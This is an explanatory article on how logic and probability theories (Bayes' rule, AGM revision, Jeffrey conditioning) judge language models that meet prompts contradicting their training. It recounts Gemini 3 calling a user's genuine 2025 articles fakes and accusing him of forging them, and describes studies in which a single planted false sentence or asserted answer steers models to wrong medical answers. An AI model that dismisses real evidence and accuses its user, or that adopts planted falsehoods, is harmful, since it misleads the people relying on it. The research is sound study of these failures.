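# Normative models of how an AI should update on evidence that contradicts its priors

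## What happens when a prompt contradicts what a language model believes?

A language model answers using what it learned in training and the text in its prompt, which may include a user's message, a document or web search results. Sometimes these two sources contradict each other, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. They use the same term when two parts of a prompt disagree. In each case, the model's answer can stay the same, change partly or change completely. Logicians, philosophers and statisticians studied the same problem for human and idealised reasoners long before language models existed. Their theories are normative, meaning that they describe how a reasoner should change its mind, rather than how people or machines actually do.

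The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran into a knowledge conflict while trying out Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model's training data ran only through 2024, as Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* notes, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025. According to Karpathy's post, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he then supplied images and articles from 2025. The model replied that they were fake, accused him of making them with generative AI, and pointed out supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries and image search thumbnails. Karpathy later realised that he had left the Google Search tool off. With the tool on, the model searched the internet and accepted the date.

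He suspected that Google had given him an earlier version with an outdated system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), so the configuration may have caused the behavior. But the behavior continued after the release. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives examples from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro had search results and still treated them, in its reasoning text, as satire, simulation or a test. Even so, it nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

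The opposite error, abandoning a correct answer because of a false claim in the prompt, is easy to produce. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 medical questions, with and without one added sentence, a plausible falsehood supporting a wrong option. Adding the sentence reduced mean accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model from the family that had called Karpathy's articles fake, fell from 83.5% to 29.9%. Models switched 45.4% of their initially correct answers to the option that the false sentence supported.

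Simply asserting a wrong answer can mislead a model more often than fabricating evidence for it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 medical questions and wrote notes that asserted a wrong answer, such as "The correct answer is D". These notes moved OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to the wrong option on 43.5% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. Fabricated clinical evidence for the same wrong options did so on 16.6%.

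Older experiments also gave conflicting results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to contradict the model's memory, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The topic may matter too. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues expected models to rely more on memory for people and places that were common in their training text, and found a relationship between familiarity and how far a context could change the answer. So there is probably no single number for how strongly a model holds to its memorised answers, and a sensible standard wouldn't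 require one.

### In-context updates and credences

Training changes a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. An algorithm compares the model's predictions of the next token (roughly, the next word) with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Once trained, the model takes a prompt as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. A page in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training therefore changes these probabilities but not the weights. This change is called an in-context update, and it lasts only while the page is in the prompt.

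To compare such an update with a theory of rational belief, one needs the model's credence in a claim: its degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Token probabilities are not yet credences, since they concern words and not claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a bridge. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and take the ratio:

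credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

The credence calculation leaves out evasive replies. If a model gives a 4% probability to "yes", 76% to "no" and 20% to replies that say neither, its credence is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 5%.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe two ways to measure a model's confidence besides token probabilities: ask the model to state it, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that even if credences exist, these techniques may fail to track them. The changes in measured confidence discussed below might therefore be changes in how the model talks rather than in what it believes.

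Repeated sampling is also noisy. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that a small open reasoning model had answered correctly and asked it each one again, with nothing added to the prompt. Of the repeat answers, 20.5% were wrong, but only 5.2% matched the wrong option that a misleading note would have named. When the prompt included the bare note, 86.0% matched that option. Noise explains some flips in experiments of this kind, so a study that counts every flip as persuasion will overstate the effect.

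Hofweber and colleagues doubt that Bayesian updating applies to present language models at all, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. In their view, fine-tuning and direct editing change a model's beliefs from outside, not through the model's response to reasons. Text in a prompt seems a better candidate for evidence than a change to the weights. We can also grade a model's outputs against a standard, as we can a weather program's, without settling whether the model is obliged to meet it.

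### A claim and a report of it

Suppose a retrieved page contains the sentence "Ben is the company's chief executive". The claim is that Ben holds the post, and the report is the fact that the page contains this sentence. A reader can be certain of the report and still doubt the claim, since pages go out of date and people make mistakes or lie. Gemini 3 made a similar distinction in its replies to Karpathy, where it accepted that the articles were there but disputed where they came from.

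Models respond to who makes a report. When Linzmayer and Elhadad attributed the bare note to a clinical guideline, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than it did with no note. The increase was 53 points when no source was named and only 4 points when the source was the patient.

A true report may also concern a claim that is related to the one at issue but distinct from it. For example, a page correctly stating that Ben ran the company in 2015 should do little to raise a model's confidence that he runs it now. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models accurate passages about the wrong year, place or entity. On questions the models had answered correctly without a passage, these passages led them to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, compared with 75.4% for plainly false passages.

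### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule links the report to the claim. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the credence. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior.

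Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and each independent piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm by ten gives the value in decibans, a common unit.

Say someone gives rain a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, or about −6 decibans. The barometer then falls, which is four times as probable before rain as before dry weather. That adds 6 decibans, bringing the total to 0, or 50%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the credence to 80%, and a third to about 94%. The third sign adds fewer percentage points than the others, though it is equally strong evidence. So a model that moves from 94% to 99% may have made a larger update than one that moves from 40% to 60%.

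*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same sum to models that learn from examples in their prompt, but discounts the evidence because it grows more slowly than the number of examples.

Whether the articles were independent evidence matters a good deal in the Gemini case. If Karpathy had been playing a trick, he would have been almost as likely to forge ten articles as one, so the tenth should have added little to the first. If Gemini believed firmly enough in the trick, it could dismiss all ten and still follow Bayes' rule. The mistake was arguably in its prior. People use a model after its training has ended, often a year or more after, so it should give a high credence to a date past the end of its training data before anyone shows it an article.

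### Coherent, calibrated, right

A judgement on any update can mean several things, and discussions of stubborn or gullible models often run them together.

An update is coherent if the model's resulting credences obey the rules of probability. A model that gives 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation is incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues, following a 1998 argument by the philosopher James Joyce, explain why this is a flaw in any system that aims at truth. Suppose we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and add up the scores. This is a version of the Brier score, and lower is better. The pair 60% and 60% scores 0.52 whether the claim is true or false, which is worse than the 0.50 that the coherent pair 50% and 50% scores either way. Coherence over time also requires that the same independent pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior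 in whatever order they arrive.

Coherence is a weak requirement, however. A model that treated web pages as equally likely to name the right chief executive or a wrong one could satisfy every rule of probability and never learn anything from a page. It would lack calibration, the agreement of credences with outcomes. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated model holds with 70% credence turn out to be true. Establishing calibration takes many answers and a record of what was true.

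In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of real experimental results in biology and asked after each one for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would rank the true one higher about three times in four. Yet their average Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always says 50%, mainly because the probabilities they stated were too low. Their updates were also larger than the outcomes justified and depended on the order of the evidence.

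A model can update correctly and still reach a wrong answer. In MedMisBench's main test every added note is false, but the model has no way of knowing that. If clinical guidelines are nearly always correct, a model that gives them appropriate weight will lose points when a note invents one, while a model that ignores every note will get a perfect score for resistance. Linzmayer and Elhadad avoid part of this problem by also testing true notes, which raised all three of their models above 88% accuracy. Even so, how much a model should trust a note depends on how often such notes are true in actual use, and a test with equal numbers of true and false notes doesn't measure that. The drops in accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured are still alarming in a medical setting, but they don't show how much of the change in the models' answers was unreasonable.

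### The chief-executive case

A simple example makes the standards easier to compare. A model learned in training that Ann is the chief executive of a company, and its credence that Ben holds the job is 5%. A search tool then adds to the prompt a web page that names Ben as chief executive.

The prior odds for Ben are 1 to 19, or about −12.8 decibans. For the model to reach even odds, the page must be 19 times as probable if Ben has the job as if Ben does not. For it to reach 95% confidence that Ben has the job, that ratio must be 361. It is unclear whether an ordinary web page is such strong evidence. The company may well have changed its chief executive since the training data ended, but the page may also be out of date, concern another company with a similar name, or come from someone trying to mislead the model.

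Three standards could apply here. In AGM revision, a logic named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, a reasoner either accepts a sentence or does not, and should accept the new sentence while keeping as many of the old ones as consistency allows. Jeffrey conditioning, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is a probability rule for updating a reasoner's other credences when evidence shifts one credence without making anything certain. Bayesian models of source reliability, such as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's, derive the size of the shift from the probability that the source's report depends on the truth, so the company's own website and an anonymous forum post would move the 5% by different amounts.

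## What does AGM revision ask of a reasoner who learns something surprising?

In AGM revision, a reasoner accepts a sentence, accepts its negation or has no opinion on it. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gave the theory its standard form. The theory grew partly out of Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work on how legal codes change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Repealing a rule achieves nothing if the remaining rules still imply it, and the same is true of dropping a belief that other beliefs imply.

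### Belief sets and three ways to change them

A belief set K is a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, meaning that K contains every sentence that follows from it. If Cn(A) is the set of all consequences of a set A, then K = Cn(K). Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has noticed.

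Suppose an agent believes that Ann is chief executive, that there is only one chief executive, and that the chief executive signs the accounts. Its belief set also contains "Ben is not chief executive" and "Ann signs the accounts", because the three beliefs imply them.

AGM has three operations on a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
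- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two, with ¬p for the negation of p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

An agent that learns Ben is chief executive first stops believing that he isn't, then adds the belief that he is. The order matters because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. If the agent added the new belief first, it would end up believing every sentence in the language and couldn't tell which ones it had believed before.

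Unlike expansion, which has only one possible result, contraction has many. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's method, which they called partial meet contraction, is to list the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, select the best, and keep what the selected subsets have in common. They leave open what makes a subset "best".

### The eight postulates

The postulates are conditions that any reasonable method of revision should meet. The first six are the basic ones, and the last two concern learning a conjunction, p ∧ q ("p and q").

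| Postulate | In symbols | In words | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences | Accepting that Ben is chief executive and that the chief executive signs the accounts, but not that Ben signs them |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new sentence | Learning that Ben has the job and staying undecided about it |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only what the old beliefs and the new sentence jointly imply | Learning that Ben has moved office and concluding, with no other grounds, that he is ill |
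| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new sentence fits the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it | Learning that Ben works at the company and dropping the belief that Ann runs it |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | A consistent sentence never leads to a contradiction | Believing that Ann and Ben both have the job and that only one person does |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference | Reaching different beliefs from "Ben is in and Ann is out" and "Ann is out and Ben is in" |
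| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together gives no more than learning p and then adding q | Concluding that Ann has left from "Ben has the job and lives in Leeds", when learning the first half and adding the second would not imply it |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | It also gives no less, if q fits what the agent believes after learning p | Concluding from "Ben has the job" that Ann has left, but not from "Ben has the job and lives in Leeds", when Leeds was no surprise |

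The AGM postulates settle less about a revision when the new sentence is surprising. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, call a revision mild if the new sentence p is consistent with K and severe if p contradicts K. In a mild revision, inclusion and vacuity fully determine the result. In a severe revision, which is the kind a knowledge conflict requires, vacuity does not apply, and inclusion rules nothing out because K + p already contains every sentence.

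### Which beliefs go when Ben has the job?

Suppose the agent now learns that Ben is chief executive. It must give up "Ben is not chief executive". Since "Ann is chief executive" and "there is only one chief executive" together imply that sentence, the agent must also give up at least one of them, but it may keep the other. It may also keep "the chief executive signs the accounts", which conflicts with nothing.

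The postulates leave the rest open. If we consider only Ann and Ben, a possible world specifies whether each has the job and whether the chief executive signs the accounts. Ben has the job in four of these worlds: alone or jointly with Ann, with the chief executive signing or not. The revised belief set consists of the sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible after the revision. The postulates let the agent select any combination of the four worlds, as long as it selects at least one, so they permit 15 results. The agent may end up believing that Ben has replaced Ann or that they share the job, or it may have no opinion about whether Ann has the job.

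If it selects all four, it also loses its belief about who signs the accounts, though it has learned nothing relevant to it. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the postulates permit an agent to discard all its old beliefs whenever a new sentence contradicts one of them. This is an odd result for what people often call a theory of minimal change. One reply is to add a postulate that protects beliefs unrelated to the input, and logicians have shown that AGM is compatible with such additions.

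Another reply is to revise a belief base, which lists the agent's basic beliefs without their consequences. The base here has three members, and two of its subsets are as large as possible without implying that Ben doesn't have the job. One drops the belief about Ann and the other drops "there is only one". The 15 results shrink to three (drop the belief about Ann, drop "there is only one", or drop both), and all three keep the sentence about the accounts. Dropping the belief about Ann also removes "Ann signs the accounts", because it was only a consequence of the base, whereas a belief set doesn't record which beliefs depend on which.

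The agent needs an ordering to choose among the permitted results. In 1988 Adam Grove proposed ranking possible worlds by their distance from what the agent believes. Worlds in which all its beliefs are true come first, and the others follow in order of plausibility. To revise by p, the agent finds the nearest worlds in which p is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. Grove proved that this procedure produces exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates. If the world in which Ben has replaced Ann is nearest, the agent stops believing that Ann is chief executive. At a company known for appointing pairs of chief executives, the world in which they share the job might be nearer.

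Gärdenfors instead ranked sentences by their epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry and so how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. A sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences, since the agent can't give up a consequence and keep the sentence. When an agent contracts by p, another belief q stays if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. In our example, "there is only one" amounts to "Ann and Ben are not both chief executive", and it survives if it is more entrenched than "Ben is not chief executive". Gärdenfors thought that general laws should usually outrank single facts because they explain more, so the agent would keep the rule about one chief executive and drop the belief that Ann holds the job. Entrenchment and Grove's ranking allow exactly the same revisions.

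The outcome of a revision therefore depends mostly on the ordering, but AGM gives limited guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists this among the obstacles to putting the theory into practice. It also notes that revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Two agents can have the same belief set and rightly revise it in different ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote with the party. Their belief sets are identical, but on learning that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her to vote against it. Anyone checking a language model's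 revised answer would therefore need to know more than its earlier answers.

### Recovery

Recovery is the most debated postulate for contraction. It requires that K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so an agent that gives up p and then adds it back regains all its old beliefs. This seems right for someone who briefly doubts that there is a dollar in their pocket, but wrong for someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later says that she did have a child, recovery requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again, even though the only evidence for them was the novel.

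Contraction on belief bases avoids this result. The alternatives for belief sets have their own problems. Under severe withdrawal, for example, if an agent holds two unrelated beliefs, giving up at least one of them means also giving up the other.

The dispute over recovery matters less for revision than for contraction alone. Contracting by ¬p readmits some worlds in which p is true, and recovery forbids readmitting any in which p is false. But revision then adds p, which excludes any worlds where p is false anyway. An agent can therefore violate recovery and still satisfy every postulate for revision. Recovery becomes important when an agent withdraws a belief without replacing it, as it might after discovering that a source is worthless.

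### Must the agent accept what it reads?

Success is the most controversial postulate for revision. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, repeat the standard objection that rational agents often reject information that contradicts their beliefs, or accept only part of it. If every sentence in a prompt counted as an input, success would require a model to believe all the consistent ones. Zhou and colleagues led models to wrong medical answers with a single false sentence, and by this standard the models would have been right to believe it.

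AGM's defenders can answer that this misuses the theory. Freund and Lehmann explain that AGM assumes the agent has some good reason to prefer the new sentence to its old beliefs. They add that this "is obviously not the right one in every situation". Gärdenfors took revision to begin only once the agent has accepted the new sentence. This answer works, but it greatly limits AGM's use. A model looking at a doubtful web page mainly has to decide whether to accept what the page says, and on this interpretation AGM applies only after that decision.

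Other logicians have built the decision whether to accept an input into the theory, which they call non-prioritized revision. In David Makinson's screened revision, some core beliefs are immune to revision, and the agent rejects any input that contradicts them. In credibility-limited revision, the agent revises as AGM requires if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise changes nothing. A weaker condition replaces AGM's success postulate. *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) calls it relative success: the agent either accepts the input or keeps its prior beliefs. The operators in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) likewise ignore an input that would destabilise the agent's beliefs.

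Garapa and colleagues study a version with a middle option. The agent accepts highly credible sentences and ignores incredible ones. If a sentence falls in between, the agent doesn't accept it but stops believing its negation. Suppose "Ben is chief executive" falls in this middle group, and accepting it would have led the agent to conclude that Ben replaced Ann. The agent then believes that one of the two has the job but has no opinion on which. This is a sensible response to an ordinary web page, but plain AGM revision doesn't allow it.

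These theories are still limited for knowledge conflicts because they sort sentences into credible and incredible, whereas people usually want to sort sources. "Ben is chief executive" is either in C or not, whether it appears on the company's website or in an anonymous forum post. Treating a sentence as incredible can also make an agent very rigid. Under one condition that Garapa and colleagues discuss, the agent must still believe the negation of an incredible sentence after revising by any credible one. Had Gemini 3 treated "it is 2025" as incredible in this sense, no credible article could have led it to accept that sentence. It did accept it once it could search, so it was not that rigid.

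### What is the input?

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, think the trouble with the success postulate comes from a deeper omission. They think researchers wrote down postulates and argued that these sounded reasonable, without saying what an agent observes or what status its observations have. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, drops a textbook and a much lighter novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. After one trial, the scientist will probably not accept that weight makes no difference. Whether the success postulate is reasonable depends on whether the input is the observation that the books landed together or the claim that weight makes no difference.

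Friedman and Halpern describe two ways to treat observations. If observations are knowledge, the success postulate, which requires the agent to believe what it has just observed, is trivially right. But the agent can then never observe p and later observe ¬p, because both cannot be true of an unchanging world. A model that reads two contradictory web pages does not fit this description. If observations are fallible, the agent has to weigh a new observation against its existing beliefs and may reject it, so success fails. Friedman and Halpern wanted more work on this second kind of theory, and they sketch one in which the agent considers how plausible the observation would be in each possible world, which is close to using a likelihood ratio.

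An obvious fix is to use the report as the input instead of the claim. The agent then learns that a page names Ben, which it can easily accept. But this may make the agent too stubborn. If its beliefs did not rule out such a page, vacuity applies, so it adds the report, keeps everything else, and still believes that Ann has the job. The page can affect that belief only if the agent already believed something like "a page will name Ben only if Ben has the job". But then it also believed that no page would name Ben, so the report contradicts its beliefs. The ordering again determines whether it gives up its trust in such pages or its belief about Ann.

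AGM also assumes that the world stays the same while the agent's information changes. Logicians call this case "revision" and use "update" for learning that the world has changed, though elsewhere "update" covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an agent who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone says there is a book on the table, the agent should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone says that a book has just been put there, the agent should not, because the magazine may have been there all along.

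The difference matters for language models, because Ann may have lost the job after the training data ended. One approach is to attach a date to each sentence. "Ann was chief executive in 2024" and "Ben is chief executive in 2026" don't contradict each other, so the reasoner only has to give up the belief that nothing changed between those years.

### One surprise after another

A model often reads several pages in a row, but AGM provides little guidance on successive revisions. If the second input is consistent with what the agent believes after the first, the postulates require the same result as a single revision by the conjunction of the two. If it contradicts those beliefs, the postulates place almost no constraint on how the earlier history affects the result.

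In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four more postulates to fill this gap. They govern how an agent revises its beliefs when it learns p and then q.

- C1: if q implies p, the result is the same as learning q alone. A detailed report makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant.
- C2: if q implies ¬p, the result is also the same as learning q alone. A contradicting report cancels the earlier one.
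- C3: if learning q alone would lead the agent to believe p, then it believes p after learning p and then q.
- C4: if learning q alone would not lead the agent to believe ¬p, then neither does learning p and then q.

*An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) pairs the postulates with matching conditions on Grove's ranking of worlds by plausibility. Learning p leaves the order among the p-worlds unchanged, and likewise among the ¬p-worlds. A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world must remain more plausible, and one that was at least as plausible must remain at least as plausible.

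The four postulates still allow some strange revisions. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees an animal that appears to be a bird, sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is not a bird. They should presumably still believe that it is red. Under Craig Boutilier's "natural revision", which satisfies all four postulates, they give up this belief. Natural revision changes the ranking as little as possible, so learning "red" promotes only the most plausible red worlds, which all contain red birds, and leaves red mammals no more plausible than brown ones. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) adds a postulate that preserves the belief that the animal is red if "red" is consistent with what the agent would believe on learning only that the animal is not a bird.

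Freund and Lehmann discovered a different problem with C2. It contradicts AGM if revision works on belief sets alone. Suppose an agent with any consistent belief set K learns a contradiction and then a tautology, a sentence true in every world. A tautology implies the negation of a contradiction, so by C2 the first step should make no difference, and the agent should end up with K. But learning a contradiction turns every belief set into the set of all sentences, so the agent's final beliefs can't depend on K. Darwiche and Pearl avoided this contradiction in 1997 by revising the whole ranking of worlds instead of the belief set. Two agents that believe the same sentences can then differ in their rankings, as Abe and Bob did.

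A ranking can also change while the beliefs stay the same. Friedman and Halpern describe an agent that believes both p and q, but believes q more firmly. If it learns that they are not both true, it keeps q. If it first observes p, which it already believed, and then learns that they are not both true, it may reasonably keep p. Similarly, a page confirming that Ann is chief executive would leave the belief set unchanged, but could make the agent more likely to conclude from a later page that Ann and Ben share the job.

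The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised an objection to C2. In his example, two coins are in separate closed boxes. Alice reports that the first shows heads, and Bert that the second does. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, then report that both coins show tails. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, says that the first shows heads. Elmer has said nothing about the second coin, so we should presumably go on believing Dora that it shows tails. But Elmer's report contradicts the combined report of Carla and Dora, so C2 requires us to discard that whole report and return to believing Bert that the second coin shows heads.

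Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, reply that the story omits information needed to judge it. They build probability models of the five reports. In one, the witnesses' errors are independent, and the second coin probably shows tails (91% if the parameter for the witnesses' errors is 0.1). In another, Carla and Dora tend to be wrong together, so evidence against Carla is also evidence against Dora, and the second coin probably shows heads (90% with the same parameter). So C2 can give the right or wrong answer for the same sequence of sentences, depending on how the sources are related. Suppose a page names a new chief executive and a new finance director, and a better source contradicts it on the chief executive. Whether to keep believing the page about the finance director depends on why it was wrong about the chief executive, and the four postulates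 don't supply that information.

### Applying a pass-or-fail standard to graded credences

A belief set contains only full beliefs, which the agent treats as certain for the time being. To apply AGM to an agent with credences, one must decide which credences count as belief, for example by setting a threshold at 95%.

Some of the postulates then give useful tests, because a violation is suspicious however reliable the source was. If a model accepts that Ben has replaced Ann but still answers "Ann" when asked who signs the accounts, something has gone wrong, wherever it read about Ben. Something has also gone wrong if its answer changes when someone rewords the page without changing its meaning. Closure is harder to test, because if belief only requires probability above a threshold, even a coherent agent can believe two sentences without believing their conjunction.

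Success is a poor test for such an agent. In the chief-executive case, a model might read a page that justifies raising its probability from 5% to 50%. If it does so, it fails success, because 50% is far below any sensible threshold for belief. If it jumps to 99%, it passes, although the page doesn't justify this. The middle option in Garapa and colleagues' theory comes closest to the right answer, since the agent stops believing that Ben doesn't have the job and does not yet believe that he does. But that option doesn't distinguish 50% from 30% or 70%.

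AGM does have one advantage over ordinary conditioning, in which an agent applies Bayes' rule to evidence it treats as certain. An AGM agent can learn p today and ¬p tomorrow, whereas an agent that conditions on p gives it probability 1, which no later evidence can lower.

Pacuit and colleagues relate AGM revision to conditioning by using probabilities that can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. They show that when the number of possibilities is finite, a rule satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if it can be produced by conditioning such a probability function on the input and keeping the sentences whose probability is then 1 or infinitesimally close to 1. AGM is therefore the right standard for an agent that has only infinitesimal doubts about its old beliefs and none about the new sentence. A model that reads about Ben on a web page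 has larger doubts about both its old beliefs and what the page says.

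## What does Jeffrey conditioning do with evidence that is itself uncertain?

Ordinary conditioning, like AGM revision, treats new information as settled. After learning a sentence E, the agent sets its credence in every claim to its old credence in that claim given E. The probability of E given E is 1, so a model that conditioned on "Ben is chief executive" would become certain that Ben has the job, even if the page it had read was doubtful.

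Jeffrey thought that much of our evidence doesn't involve learning a sentence for certain. In an example from his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems to be green but could be blue. The glance changes their credences, perhaps to 60% for green and 40% for blue, but they haven't learned any sentence for certain that accounts for the change. "The cloth is green" is too strong, and "the cloth looks greenish" leaves out most of what they saw.

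In *Decision*, Jeffrey gives another example from his own life. He and his wife saw a man on Broadway surrounded by police and cameramen, and by the time the man had shaken their hands, they had no doubt that he was Mayor Dinkins. They couldn't have listed the sensations that convinced them. They could put some of the evidence into words, such as that the people in uniform were police, but this was uncertain too, because they might all have been actors.

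Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues that no new rule is needed if the propositions an agent can learn form a richer set than the ones it wants to update, because Jeffrey's kind of learning is then a type of Bayesian learning. In the candlelight case, the agent would condition on a proposition describing the experience itself. This is mathematically possible, but it requires a prior probability for having exactly that experience, which few people could supply.

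### The rule and the rigidity condition

Let C be the claim that the evidence bears on directly, and let q be the agent's new credence in C. Jeffrey's rule then gives the new credence in any other claim H:

P′(H) = P(H | C) × q + P(H | not-C) × (1 − q)

Here P stands for the old credences and P′ for the new ones. The new credence is a weighted average of the credence that ordinary conditioning would give if the agent learned C and the credence it would give if the agent learned that C is false. When q is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. If there are more than two possibilities, such as green, blue and violet, and exactly one of them must be true, the sum has one term for each possibility.

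The rule follows from the laws of probability and one further assumption, called rigidity:

P′(H | C) = P(H | C) and P′(H | not-C) = P(H | not-C)

In words, the evidence changes how probable C is, but not how probable H would be if C were true or if it were false. The term comes from mechanics, where kinematics treats the rods in a machine as perfectly rigid, so that they pass on motion without distorting it. Jeffrey wanted conditional credences to pass on changes of opinion in the same way, though he expected them to do so only within rough limits.

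In the chief-executive case, C is "Ben is chief executive", and the model's credence in it starts at 5%. Suppose the page justifies raising that to 32%, a figure that depends on how reliable the page is. Let H be "the company will change its strategy", which the model considers 60% likely if Ben has the job and 10% likely if he doesn't. Its credence in H starts at 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 12.5%, and rises to 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68, or 26%, after the update.

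| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has the job, strategy changes | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Ben has the job, strategy stays | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Ben doesn't have the job, strategy changes | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Ben doesn't have the job, strategy stays | 85.5% | 61.2% |

Jeffrey conditioning multiplies the first two rows by 6.4 and the last two by about 0.72, so the proportions within each pair stay the same. Conditional credences in the other direction do change. For example, the probability that Ben has the job, given that the strategy changes, rises from 24% to 74%.

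Whether rigidity holds therefore depends on the choice of C, and that choice can be wrong. If the page also mentions that Ben plans to sell the factories, it affects the model's credence about strategy directly as well as through Ben's appointment, so the 60% should not stay fixed.

Because q can be less than 1, the agent can also revise its probability later. For example, a model can lower its probability from 32% to 10% after reading a correction.

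### The smallest change that fits

Many sets of credences give C a probability of 32%. One way to choose among them is to take the set closest to the old credences, measured by relative entropy:

D = sum over all possibilities w of P′(w) × log₂(P′(w) / P(w))

D is zero if the credences don't change and positive otherwise. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell explained in a 1982 paper on updating subjective probability that Jeffrey's rule gives the credences with the smallest D among those that meet the new constraint.

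This is because D is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the old and new credences in C, so the constraint fixes it, here at about 0.53 bits. The second measures how far the credences conditional on C and on not-C have moved. It is never negative, and it is zero only if those credences haven't moved, which is the rigidity condition. If the model raised C to 32% and also raised the probability of a new strategy under Ben from 60% to 90%, D would be about 0.63 bits.

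The rule therefore changes only what the evidence gives reason to change. AGM's postulates don't guarantee this, since they allow an agent to drop its belief about who signs the accounts when it learns about Ben.

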